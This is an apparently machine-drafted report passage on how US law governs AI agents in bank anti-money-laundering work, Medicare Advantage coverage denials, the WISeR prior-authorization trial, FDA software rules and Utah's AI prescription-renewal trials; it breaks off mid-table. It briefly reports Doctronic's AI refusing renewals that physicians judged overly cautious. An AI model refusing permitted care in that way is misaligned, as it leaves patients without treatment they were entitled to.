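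The OCC wrote in its spring risk report that banks "may consider expanding" generative and agentic AI to material financial decisions, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). The wording suggests that most banks were not yet using agents for such decisions. The OCC also listed reasons for caution, including poor explainability and unsettled methods of validation. These problems would exist even without footnote 3, so the exclusion is probably not the main cause of banks' caution. It may well matter for minor internal uses, where a bank no longer has to ask whether each drafting tool needs a full validation.

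### Singapore and the United Kingdom

CRA describes international approaches as increasingly divergent, and they differ considerably on agents. In November 2025 Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore, proposed guidelines on AI risk that expressly include generative AI and agents. Financial institutions would keep an inventory of their AI, rate each use by its impact, its complexity and their reliance on it, and apply controls, including human oversight, in proportion to that rating.

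Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied its model risk principles to banks that use internal models to calculate their capital. Its definition of a model includes systems with qualitative outputs, so a language model that writes a credit assessment could fall within it. The bank must make a senior manager responsible for model risk. Neither the UK nor the US approach requires a person to approve every output, but a UK bank can apply the same framework to its scorecard and its agent, while a US bank has to work out its own framework for the agent.

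### Two agents for money-laundering alerts

Banks must watch for signs of money laundering and normally have 30 days from detecting suspicious facts to report them to the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. Monitoring software produces alerts, most of which turn out to be false alarms. If the $80 billion bank gets 10,000 alerts a month and an investigator needs 20 minutes for each, reviewing them takes about 3,300 hours a month.

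The first agent drafts alert reviews. It collects the customer's transactions, compares them with the stated occupation, and proposes closing or escalating the alert. An investigator approves every review. If the draft cuts the work to six minutes per review, the bank needs 1,000 hours of investigators' time a month.

Sardine's *The Agentic Oversight Framework*, a vendor's white paper, proposes this design and relates it to the "four eyes" principle, under which two people review a decision. But if the agent replaces the first reviewer, only one person looks at the alert, and that person starts from the agent's assessment.

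The second agent closes the 8,000 clearest alerts itself and drafts reviews of the other 2,000. Investigators spend 200 hours on the drafts and another 133 hours checking a sample of 400 closed alerts in full. The total of 333 hours is a third of what the bank needs with the drafting agent.

If 0.5% of the automatic closures are wrong, the bank fails to report 40 suspicious cases a month and will find about two of them in its sample. Sampling is almost the only way for the bank to learn of these errors, because a money launderer will not complain about a closed alert the way a borrower might complain about a refused loan. By the time the bank finds an error, the money may be gone and the reporting deadline may have passed.

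No general rule requires a person to close each alert, so the bank may use either agent, but it remains responsible for the missing reports. If a statistical model produces the alerts, the model guidance covers that model but not the agent that dismisses the alerts. Under the OCC's framework, an examiner would probably consider the second agent riskier and could ask why the bank chose monitoring over approval.

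The Bank Secrecy Act requires independent testing, which is the most obvious way to catch a bad agent. According to FindKnowDo's *OCC Continues to Reform Community Bank Supervision and Examination*, since February 2026 OCC examiners have been able to rely more heavily on satisfactory independent testing at banks with up to $30 billion in assets, so the testing matters even more at those banks. If the tester checks the procedures but doesn't reopen the alerts the agent closed, the examiner may miss the problem too.

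The law gives the bank a firmer reason to limit the agent's tools, because a bank may not tell a customer that it has reported them. An agent that could email customers to ask about a strange transfer might reveal the report, so the bank should block its access to email or have an investigator approve each message.

The bank could also let the agent close only one well-understood type of alert, such as those triggered by a customer's annual bonus. It could test the agent on several thousand old alerts of that type, and add another type only after investigators had reopened enough closed alerts to know the error rate.

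## Medicare Advantage and human review of coverage denials

Insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans have less freedom to let AI agents act alone than US banks, which may let an agent refuse a loan or close a money-laundering alert without human approval. A federal regulation requires a physician or other suitable health professional to review any decision to refuse care as medically unnecessary before the insurer issues it. The regulation does not require this review for approvals, so an agent may be free to approve a request on its own.

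### Private insurers in a public programme

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. In traditional Medicare, the government pays doctors and hospitals for each service. In Medicare Advantage, it pays a private insurer a fixed monthly amount per member, and the insurer must cover nearly everything that traditional Medicare covers, so the insurer saves money when it refuses to pay for a treatment.

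Insurers control their spending partly through prior authorization, which requires a doctor to get the insurer's agreement to pay before treating a patient. Suppose a hospital wants to send an 80-year-old woman with a broken hip to a skilled nursing facility for 20 days of rehabilitation. If her insurer refuses, she has to go home, pay for the stay herself or appeal.

Medicare Advantage plans use prior authorization widely, and many insurers hire technology firms to make the decisions, according to the USC Schaeffer Center. Traditional Medicare has hardly used it. In 2023, prior authorization applied to less than 1% of spending on Part B, which mostly covers outpatient care, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*.

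Medicare pays only for care that is "reasonable and necessary", a test known as medical necessity. Ziegler explains in *AI-Generated Denials* that neither Congress nor the health department has adopted a binding definition, and that many scholars consider some vagueness inevitable because patients differ and medicine keeps changing. Medicare has published fixed criteria for some services, but for others an agent would have to make something close to a clinical judgment.

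### Decisions about the individual patient

Under 42 CFR 422.101(c), an insurer must base decisions about medical necessity on Medicare's coverage criteria, the patient's medical history, the physician's recommendations and the clinical notes. It must also involve its medical director where appropriate.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained how this applies to software in its *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements* (2024). Insurers may use AI to help make coverage decisions, as the law firm Reed Smith (2024) told its clients, but they remain responsible for following the rules. A tool that bases decisions on a larger data set instead of the patient's own records does not comply.

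CMS's main example is software that predicts how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. If the software predicts that the woman with the broken hip will need 14 days, the insurer may plan around that number, but it cannot stop paying on day 14 because of the prediction alone. It must first reassess her and find that she no longer needs that level of care. The insurer also cannot refuse a hospital admission based on an algorithm alone.

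CMS also limits how an agent may change over time. Insurers may write their own criteria only where Medicare's are incomplete, and must publish them on a website without a paywall. CMS reasons that AI may not change the published criteria because they are static. If the published criterion required four weeks of physiotherapy before a scan, but a model learned from past denials to require six, the insurer would be applying an unpublished rule. A vendor can help by keeping the criteria separate from the model, so that the insurer can show which version it applied to each request.

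These answers are CMS's reading of the regulation and have less force than the regulation itself. An insurer that ignored them would still take a considerable risk, because CMS audits the plans and can fine them or stop them from enrolling new members.

### When a clinician must review the decision

Under 42 CFR 422.566(d), as reproduced by FindLaw, a clinician must review a case when the insurer "expects to issue a partially or fully adverse medical necessity" decision. The reviewer must hold a current, unrestricted licence and have relevant expertise, including knowledge of Medicare's coverage criteria. Unlike M-25-21 or Article 14 of the EU AI Act, this regulation clearly requires an approval step, though only for this kind of decision.

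| What the agent proposes | Must a clinician review it first under 422.566(d)? |
|---|---|
| Approve all 20 days | No |
| Approve 10 of the 20 days as medically necessary | Yes, because the decision is partly adverse |
| Refuse the stay as medically unnecessary | Yes |
| Refuse because the facility is outside the plan's network | No, because the ground is not medical necessity |
| Ask the hospital for more records | No |

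The fourth row shows a significant gap. CMS lets insurers refuse care for reasons such as network limits or a failure to follow prior authorization procedures, and 422.566(d) does not require a clinician to check those refusals. An agent could apparently issue these refusals alone, even if it had misread the facility's name, though the patient could still appeal.

The last row also matters because an agent that keeps requesting records can delay care for weeks without refusing anything. The regulation partly covers this by treating a delay that would harm the patient's health as a decision, which the patient can challenge if she realises that the delay counts as one.

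The case for treating approvals and refusals differently is that a wrong refusal can leave a sick person without care, while a wrong approval usually costs the insurer money, so the insurer already has a reason to look for wrong approvals. But CMS has noted elsewhere that unnecessary procedures, especially invasive ones, may also cause patients avoidable harm. An insurer that lets an agent approve surgery should therefore check a sample of those approvals.

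### What the insurer can automate

Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 requests a day. Its agent reads each request and the attached records, compares them with the coverage criteria and approves 800. It asks for missing documents in 80 cases. In the other 120, it finds that the patient does not meet a criterion, so it drafts a refusal and sends it to a physician. If each review takes ten minutes, the physicians spend 20 hours a day on refusals, which is work for about three people.

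Even for refusals, the agent has already selected the relevant records, identified the criterion the patient fails and written the reason. The regulation sets no minimum time for the physician's review and does not require the physician to reach a view before seeing the agent's. At one minute per case, the insurer would need only two hours of physicians' time, and each refusal would still carry a licensed reviewer's name.

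A one-minute review could still breach 422.101(c), because the decision must consider the patient's own history and notes. If the agent's summary left out a recent fall and the physician read only the summary, the insurer would struggle to show that it had considered the fall.

Requiring a physician to review denials also affects which requests an insurer can save money by refusing. If physicians cost $150 an hour, a ten-minute review costs $25, so the insurer has little reason to refuse a $20 blood test. Refusing ten days in a nursing facility at $500 a day would save $5,000, so the cost of the review hardly matters. The requirement therefore discourages refusals of inexpensive care more than the refusals that can do the most harm, where patients depend on the quality of the review.

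### Lawsuits over nominal review

Several lawsuits allege that insurers have replaced clinical review with software. The best known is against UnitedHealth, whose plans covered 29% of Medicare Advantage members in 2024. It concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital.

One plaintiff, Carol Clemens, entered a skilled nursing facility in December 2023 after a life-threatening collapse. According to Ziegler's summary of the complaint, her doctor had prescribed a stay until at least 18 January, but UnitedHealth refused to pay after ten days, when she could not walk unaided or eat solid food. It rejected her appeal a day after she filed it. She went home on 3 January, fell three days later and suffered a severe brain bleed. The plaintiffs allege that the company used AI "in place of real medical professionals".

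They also allege that nH Predict has an error rate of about 90%, because insurers or judges reversed more than nine in ten of the refusals that patients appealed. This suggests that many of the contested refusals were wrong, but it is weak evidence about all refusals, because very few patients appeal and those who do probably have stronger cases.

UnitedHealth has replied that it does not use nH Predict to make coverage decisions, which it says follow Medicare's criteria. It describes the tool as a guide that helps staff and families plan a patient's care. But the health news site STAT reported in 2023 that managers at the subsidiary behind the tool had set a target of keeping patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If so, clinicians who disagreed with the software risked missing a target, and a high rate of agreement would not show that the software was right.

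A similar lawsuit in Kentucky accuses Humana, which covered 18% of Medicare Advantage members, of using AI to refuse care to elderly patients. Humana answered that it uses such tools to speed up and approve requests, keeps a "human in the loop", and lets only physicians make adverse decisions. 422.566(d) allows the division of work Humana describes, and the dispute is about whether physicians actually made those decisions.

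The Cigna case involves older technology, and it concerns employer health plans rather than Medicare Advantage. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months using a system called PxDx, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The system matched diagnoses with the tests and procedures Cigna would cover, and doctors could sign off on the mismatches in batches.

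Cigna called the report misleading. It said PxDx is a simple sorting tool that does not use AI, and that nobody goes without care because of it, since it reviews claims after treatment. But patients may still have to pay the bill. If ProPublica's figure is right, it also shows how an insurer can get a physician's sign-off at almost no cost, so that denying even a cheap test saves money.

In 2025 federal judges let parts of all three cases go forward. In the UnitedHealth case, the judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them. The judge kept the contract claims because the company's plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. An insurer that promises human decisions may therefore have to prove in court that people made them. Judges assume the plaintiffs' account is true when deciding whether to dismiss claims,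 and no court appears to have decided yet whether the reviews were a formality.

Senate investigators obtained firmer figures from insurers' documents. In October 2024, the Democratic majority staff of the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care prior authorization requests rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. The company was automating more of its reviews in those years, but the figures do not show that automation caused the increase, or how many of the extra denials were wrong. UnitedHealth said that the report mischaracterised its practices and ignored Medicare's own criteria for such care.

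In *Medicare advantage becoming a disadvantage with use of artificial intelligence*, Raza, Gerke and Silcox (2026) state that reported instances of blanket refusals with AI have increased in recent years. Some of that increase may reflect the attention the lawsuits attracted.

### Proposals that CMS left out

The Biden administration proposed a provision in the Medicare Advantage regulation for 2026 to ensure that insurers' use of AI gives patients equitable access to care. The Trump administration left it out of the final regulation, which CMS completed in April 2025, according to Patil and Graham's *The Trump Administration’s First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage*. CMS said it would keep considering whether to make rules on AI, but does not appear to have revived the proposal since.

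The omission did not affect the duty to have a clinician review refusals. CMS also dropped two other proposals that may matter more, one to clarify what counts as an insurer's internal criteria and one to require more detailed reporting. From 2026, insurers must publish their rates of approval, refusal and successful appeal, but only for all services combined, and often for several plans combined. If an insurer's agent started refusing twice as many nursing-home stays, the published rates could barely change, because they would also include thousands of routine approvals for scans.

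Ziegler argues that CMS relies too much on procedure at the start and too little on results. She thinks insurers should disclose more about their denials and patients should be able to appeal more easily. Her argument is especially persuasive for AI, because CMS can easily check that a physician signed a denial but needs data on outcomes to find out whether the physician was right.

Another CMS regulation, which takes full effect on 1 January 2027, requires insurers to run standard electronic systems for requests and records. It does not change who may refuse care, although Medical Economics' *What CMS’ 2027 AI rule means for prior authorization* (2026) calls it an "AI rule". The regulation could still lead to more automation, because an agent can process a standard electronic request more easily than a fax.

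### State laws and their limits

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits an AI tool from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may do so, after considering the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. The tool may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. The law goes further than 422.566(d) because it also covers delay, so an agent that repeatedly asked for unnecessary records could put a California insurer in breach.

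Companies that review requests for insurers write such duties into their own procedures. Altura MSO's *Denial Review and Notification* (2025), for example, requires a California-licensed physician or other competent professional to review every medical-necessity denial, including partial ones. It also states that the organisation does not pay reviewers for issuing denials.

Other states have chosen different wording:

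- Texas bars automated systems from making an adverse decision "wholly or partly", which might catch an agent that drafts a refusal for a physician to sign.
- Arizona requires a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial personally and use independent judgment.
- Nebraska only prohibits insurers from using AI as the sole basis for a denial, so a brief human review might be enough.
- Maryland's law is close to California's.

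These state laws do little for Medicare Advantage members, because federal Medicare law overrides state rules for their plans, except those on licensing and solvency. Another federal statute exempts employers that cover their workers' medical costs themselves from most state insurance law. The state laws therefore mainly protect people whose insurance the state regulates, such as those who buy their own. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, but only an act of Congress or a court ruling could override them.

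### WISeR: contractors with a share of the savings

On 1 January 2026 traditional Medicare began its own trial of AI in prior authorization, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. Six technology companies review requests in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington for services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and knee arthroscopy for osteoarthritis. CMS excluded emergency care and services where a delay would put patients at substantial risk.

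CMS's *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) allows a company to use AI alone to "affirm" a request, which means finding that Medicare will probably pay. A clinician with relevant expertise must review every non-affirmation. CMS chose some of the services partly because they would need less manual review to affirm.

Doctors may skip prior authorization, but the company then reviews their claim after the treatment and before Medicare pays. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, a clinician reviews every one of these claims, including those that Medicare pays. The agent therefore has more freedom to approve a treatment in advance than afterwards.

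Companies earn a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request. Suppose Medicare pays $1,000 on average for a visit with a steroid injection, and its regular contractors used to refuse 3% of such claims. CMS would reduce the $1,000 to $970, because Medicare would have saved the other $30 anyway. If the company's share were 15%, it would earn $145.50 for refusing the request, before an adjustment for quality, and nothing for approving it.

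CMS has tried to make wrong refusals unprofitable. A doctor may resubmit a request any number of times and discuss it with a clinician at the company, which pays for each new review. The company gets at most one payment for the same patient and service within 120 days, and loses that payment if the request later succeeds or the doctor wins an appeal. CMS also audits decisions and can pay the company less if they are inaccurate.

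Except for the audits, these safeguards work only if someone contests the refusal. If the doctor gives up after a wrong refusal, the company keeps its $145.50 unless an audit catches the mistake. The clinician meant to protect the patient works for the company that profits from refusals. Medicare Advantage insurers have a similar conflict of interest, but Medicare's regular contractors do not, because CMS pays them for the cost of their reviews.

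### First results from WISeR

The trial has reduced the use of the services it targets. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises a JAMA study in which Neprash and Barnett compared the six WISeR states with the rest of the country over the first six months. Steroid injections fell by 7% in the WISeR states and rose by 14% elsewhere. The other targeted services fell by 22% in the WISeR states and by 4% elsewhere. Services that CMS had planned to include but left out showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that prior authorization caused the drop.

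The effect faded in the second quarter, and the researchers could not tell whether the treatments patients missed were wasteful. Some of the drop may also come from delay. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that, in an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington, procedures that used to take about two weeks to complete were taking four to eight weeks just to be approved.

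Hanson also describes letters in which CMS confronted four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although it was supposed to decide within three days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all. CMS questioned "denial patterns" at Virtix Health in Washington, and threatened to withhold payment from Innovaccer in Ohio, whose online portal opened late.

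Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had resolved most of the causes. Zyter called its problems technical and said they had not affected clinical review. The letters show that requiring a clinician to review refusals does not help a patient whose request is stuck in a queue, but they do not establish whether the AI misjudged requests or whether any patient lost necessary care.

CMS released these records because the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for them. In *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) writes for EFF that an earlier batch of about 1,000 pages shows widespread delays and refusals and includes reports of harm to patients. In *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare’s New AI Review*, Terzo (2026) reports 5,944 denials and an 83-day wait. It is hard to judge accuracy from the number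 of denials alone, because accuracy depends on how many an independent clinician would have upheld.

In May the Government Accountability Office concluded that the notice launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies, and that CMS should have submitted the notice to Congress first. A Senate resolution to repeal the trial failed 46 to 50 in July. A House committee approved a ban on funding the trial, but the bill containing it stalled. The stopgap law that keeps the trial running expires on 11 December.

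## Clinical software: FDA rules and Utah's trial of autonomous prescription renewal

Medicare requires a clinician to review an insurer's refusal to pay for care, but different laws cover software that advises on the care itself. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. A developer can often avoid device regulation by leaving the decision to a clinician who can check the software's reasoning. If the software will diagnose or treat patients by itself, the developer normally needs FDA authorisation and must show that the software works. Utah is testing another route by suspending some of its own licensing rules so that an AI agent can renew prescriptions.

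### When advice to a clinician is a medical device

Software is generally a medical device under federal law if its developer intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. In 2016 Congress excluded some of the software that supports clinicians' decisions, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns and signals from equipment such as heart monitors.
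2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, because the developer does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

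A tool that suggests a lower antibiotic dose for a patient with weak kidneys could meet all four conditions if it shows the doctor the kidney result and the dosing guideline. A tool that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays fails the first condition, even if a radiologist checks every result. According to CITI Program, a research-training organisation, software for patients and caregivers also generally counts as a device, because the exclusion covers only advice to professionals.

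Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA’s Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) quotes the words "rely primarily" from the fourth condition, which resemble OMB's "principal basis" test for federal agencies. As OPM interprets it for hiring, OMB's test depends on what an official did with an AI output. The condition Congress wrote depends instead on what the developer intends and what the software makes possible. A vendor can therefore meet it by linking each recommendation to a guideline, even if busy doctors never open the link.

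Language models make the condition harder to apply because the evidence a model cites may not be what produced its advice, just as an agent's stated reasons for refusing a loan may not be what led to the refusal. The doctor can still check whether the evidence supports the advice. That check is probably enough for a dosing suggestion but not for a conclusion drawn from forty pages of notes.

### What FDA changed in January 2026

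On 6 January 2026 FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on these conditions. Covington reports that critics, including the chairman of the Senate health committee, had argued that the old version added limits Congress had not written. The new guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), gives FDA's interpretation of the statute and leaves the four conditions unchanged.

FDA has relaxed its position on software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022 it read the third condition as covering software that offers a clinician several options. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*, FDA now says it will exercise enforcement discretion if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, if a patient's allergies rule out all but one antibiotic, the software no longer has to list unsuitable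 alternatives to avoid regulation.

Enforcement discretion means that FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules for the software, even though the law does not exclude it from them. A hospital that buys such a tool relies on a policy that FDA could reverse without a vote in Congress.

FDA's commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, presented the change as a way to cut regulation and promote innovation in AI. But Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the guidance does not specifically mention AI and that FDA issued it without asking for public comment. The guidance has no section on agents, but an agent that only drafts an order for a doctor may meet the four conditions. An agent that sends the order itself will have difficulty meeting the fourth, because nobody reviews the basis for the order before it is sent.

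### Authorisation to diagnose without a doctor

FDA can authorise software to work without a clinician's review. In April 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI system for detecting diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another test in 12 months, without a specialist looking at the photographs first.

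The company tested the system on 900 adults with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Specialists at an independent reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes without relying on the software's result. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy, and the software detected 173 of them, a sensitivity of 87.4%. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, a specificity of 89.5%. Both exceeded the targets of 85% and 82.5% set before the trial.

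The software still missed 25 people with the disease and referred 65 who did not need a referral. The FDA accepted those errors for a screening test that reached people in clinics without an eye specialist. The authorisation covers only this task, so a clinic could not use the result to rule out glaucoma.

FDA has since cleared rival retinal systems, including EyeArt in 2020 and AEYE-DS in 2022. The January guidance deals with software that falls outside device regulation, so in 2026 a developer can still obtain permission for an autonomous device by testing it for a defined use. Such a trial is much harder to design for an agent that manages many conditions, since each condition has its own correct answers and dangerous mistakes. A federal research programme called Advocate aims to build agentic AI for managing cardiovascular disease, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s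 AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it sign "regulatory mitigation" agreements, which relax state rules for one company for a limited time. In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division signed one with Doctronic, a company with an AI health assistant. In the published text, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), the division promises not to enforce certain rules on unlicensed practice and telehealth while Doctronic's AI renews prescriptions under the agreed protocol. The service went live in January 2026.

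The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed professional has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a new drug or change the treatment. The original list had 192 drugs, including birth control, blood thinners and treatments for high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It left out controlled substances, attention-deficit drugs and injections, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026).

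A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The AI checks the prescription against Surescripts, a national electronic prescription network, then asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and blood tests. If the answers fit the clinical guidelines, it approves the renewal. It must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and the patient or pharmacist can ask for a physician at any time.

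The agreement reduces human review in three phases:

| Phase | Cases | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | A monthly sample of 5–10% |

These numbers define Utah's trial more precisely than a federal pilot under M-25-21, for which OMB sets no maximum size. Even so, 250 cases are too few to rule out a rare but serious error. If physicians found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%.

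The first 250 requests might also have been mostly for allergy tablets and cholesterol drugs, so blood thinners could have moved to the next phase with little testing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy has since changed this rule, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of drugs now advances separately after 250 prescriptions in that group, and only with the office's approval. If the groups match the nine classes in the original drug list, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 renewals in advance.

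The office also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list. Flecainide treats irregular heartbeats but can cause dangerous ones in some patients. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle had called the initial list "very conservative", so flecainide's removal is a reason to have outside specialists check such lists before launch.

The first 12 months ended in October 2026. The office can extend the trial but says an extension is not automatic.

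### Who answers for a wrong renewal

Utah waived only some of its own enforcement powers. Patients can still sue, and Doctronic must either carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or self-insure. Doctronic has bought such insurance, according to Medical Economics (2026). The state also bars companies in its trials from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm in their terms of use.

Every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician. The office says this puts "an accountable practitioner behind every order" and that licensing standards for these professionals are unchanged. But in the agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician whose only role is to be the named prescriber, and who relies on the AI without dealing directly with the patient. A patient might still win damages, but the division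 has given up much of its power to discipline that physician.

Utah cannot waive federal law. Doctronic's AI talks to patients and is eventually meant to act before a physician reviews its work, so it seems to fall outside the exclusion for decision support. According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws technically do not allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. That lets the trial continue without the kind of evidence FDA required for the retinal system.

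### Results from the first five months

In May, Utah published results from the trial's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When they did not agree, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate.

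For every 1,000 requests, that means the AI recommended 720 renewals. The first physician wanted more information in about 65 of those cases, and the second agreed with the first in about 22. The 97% figure is somewhat favourable to the AI because the second physician reviewed only the disagreements, which could only raise the rate. A second review of the other 655 might have found renewals that the first physician should have questioned.

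The AI declined to renew in the remaining 28% of cases. Physicians agreed with 69% of these decisions and thought the others overly cautious. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other co-founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That would help patients who faced needless delays, but it would also change the system the physicians had tested, so the company would need to repeat at least some of the review to show that the extra approvals were safe.

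*Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with one another. This is encouraging if the reviewers are careful, but doctors can also agree because neither looked closely. The data came from a small sample and were supplied by Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has begun an independent evaluation.

Utah's agreement with Doctronic lists the agreement rate as a benchmark but sets no minimum. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, which renews psychiatric drugs. Legion needs agreement above 98% in its first 250 cases and above 99% in the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's rates of 91% and 97% would both fall short of those thresholds.

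The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that about three months into the trial, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Physicians were approving every renewal at the time, so this shows little about how safe the AI would be without their review. Outside testers found that the system might be vulnerable to deliberate misuse. The office had only anecdotal evidence of benefits, such as service at night and in several languages.

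### Objections from doctors

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members, to suspend the trial immediately. The members complained that the board had learned of the trial only after it had started. They argued that each refill requires a fresh clinical assessment, because patients may develop side effects or stay on a drug that no longer suits them.

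The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. These were good reasons not to stop the first phase, but they did not show whether the later phases would be safe.

The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine doctors, addressed those phases in June, objecting to letting an AI approve renewals without a physician's review at the time. It wrote that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. It also argued that agreement between the AI and its reviewers does not by itself show that the AI is safe to use alone.

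Doctronic replies that ordinary renewals are less careful than these objections imply. Its proposal to the state says that clinicians often renew prescriptions without clinical interaction with the patient. If so, an AI that asks every patient about side effects could catch problems that a hurried doctor would miss. Delays in renewal also harm people who run out of medicine.

The company has a point about the comparison, but its evidence does not show which process is safer. The company cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which its AI and the clinicians chose matching treatment plans 99.2% of the time. Choosing a treatment in urgent care is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another three months. A better test would compare patients who renewed prescriptions through the AI with similar patients who renewed through ordinary practices, and count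 missed doses, side effects and hospital visits in each group.

The AI also depends heavily on what patients say. A patient may truthfully report a blood test without knowing that the result was abnormal. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considers whether to require access to patients' existing health records. The office's later presentation to the board lists better record access and continuity of care among the improvements to the trial. The office and the board have set up a joint working group, and officials have asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

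### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah has gone beyond renewals. In September 2026 Nolla Health launched a trial there in which AI issues first prescriptions for acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. The system then issues prescriptions itself for 500 patients, and physicians review them afterwards. After that, the company checks only a sample.

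The system's scope is much narrower than Doctronic's. It can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and it must block or refer severe cases, minors and people who are pregnant or breastfeeding. Utah's general rules for such trials require at least 95% agreement with physicians, and no missed exclusions, before a company can apply to reduce physician review. A severe adverse event returns the whole system to full review.

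The system also analyses photographs of patients' faces, so it probably fails the first condition of the FDA exclusion. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether the system is a medical device and, if so, whether FDA authorised it before the trial began. She also asks whether federal law allows anyone but a licensed human to prescribe these drugs. Utah says its agreements do not change FDA's authority, but this does not answer her questions.

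### Transparency rules and hospital contracts

Hospitals need information from the vendor to judge a tool's limits. In 2023 the federal office that certifies health record software, now called ASTP/ONC, required developers to explain decision-support tools in certified products. Users must be able to see a tool's instructions, known risks and maintenance practices, according to Healthcare Dive. For predictive tools, including those based on AI, the developer must also give detailed information about the tool's origins, often called a "model card". These requirements took effect at the start of 2025.

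The model card requirements apply only when the developer supplies the tool as part of certified software, as Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains. An agent that a hospital buys separately and connects to its records may therefore come without a model card.

On 29 December 2025 ASTP/ONC published a proposed rule, HTI-5, that would remove the model card requirements along with more than half of the agency's certification criteria. The agency cites a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*. A hospital's purchasing committee can use model cards to compare products and plan its own tests, even if doctors seldom read them during a consultation.

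The rule was still a proposal in late August 2026. Drummond Group's *How the HTI-5 Proposed Rule Affects ASTP/ONC Certification* advises developers to keep the existing features until the rule is final. If the agency adopts it as written, the model-card requirement would end on the day the final rule is published, according to Holland & Knight (2026). A hospital that wants the information after that should require it in the contract.

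Other rules also bind mainly the vendor or the prescriber, so a hospital has to turn them into conditions of purchase. It could ask for the following:

| Legal issue | Possible condition in the contract |
|---|---|
| FDA status | Proof of authorisation for the hospital's intended use, or written reasons why the tool meets all four conditions for exclusion |
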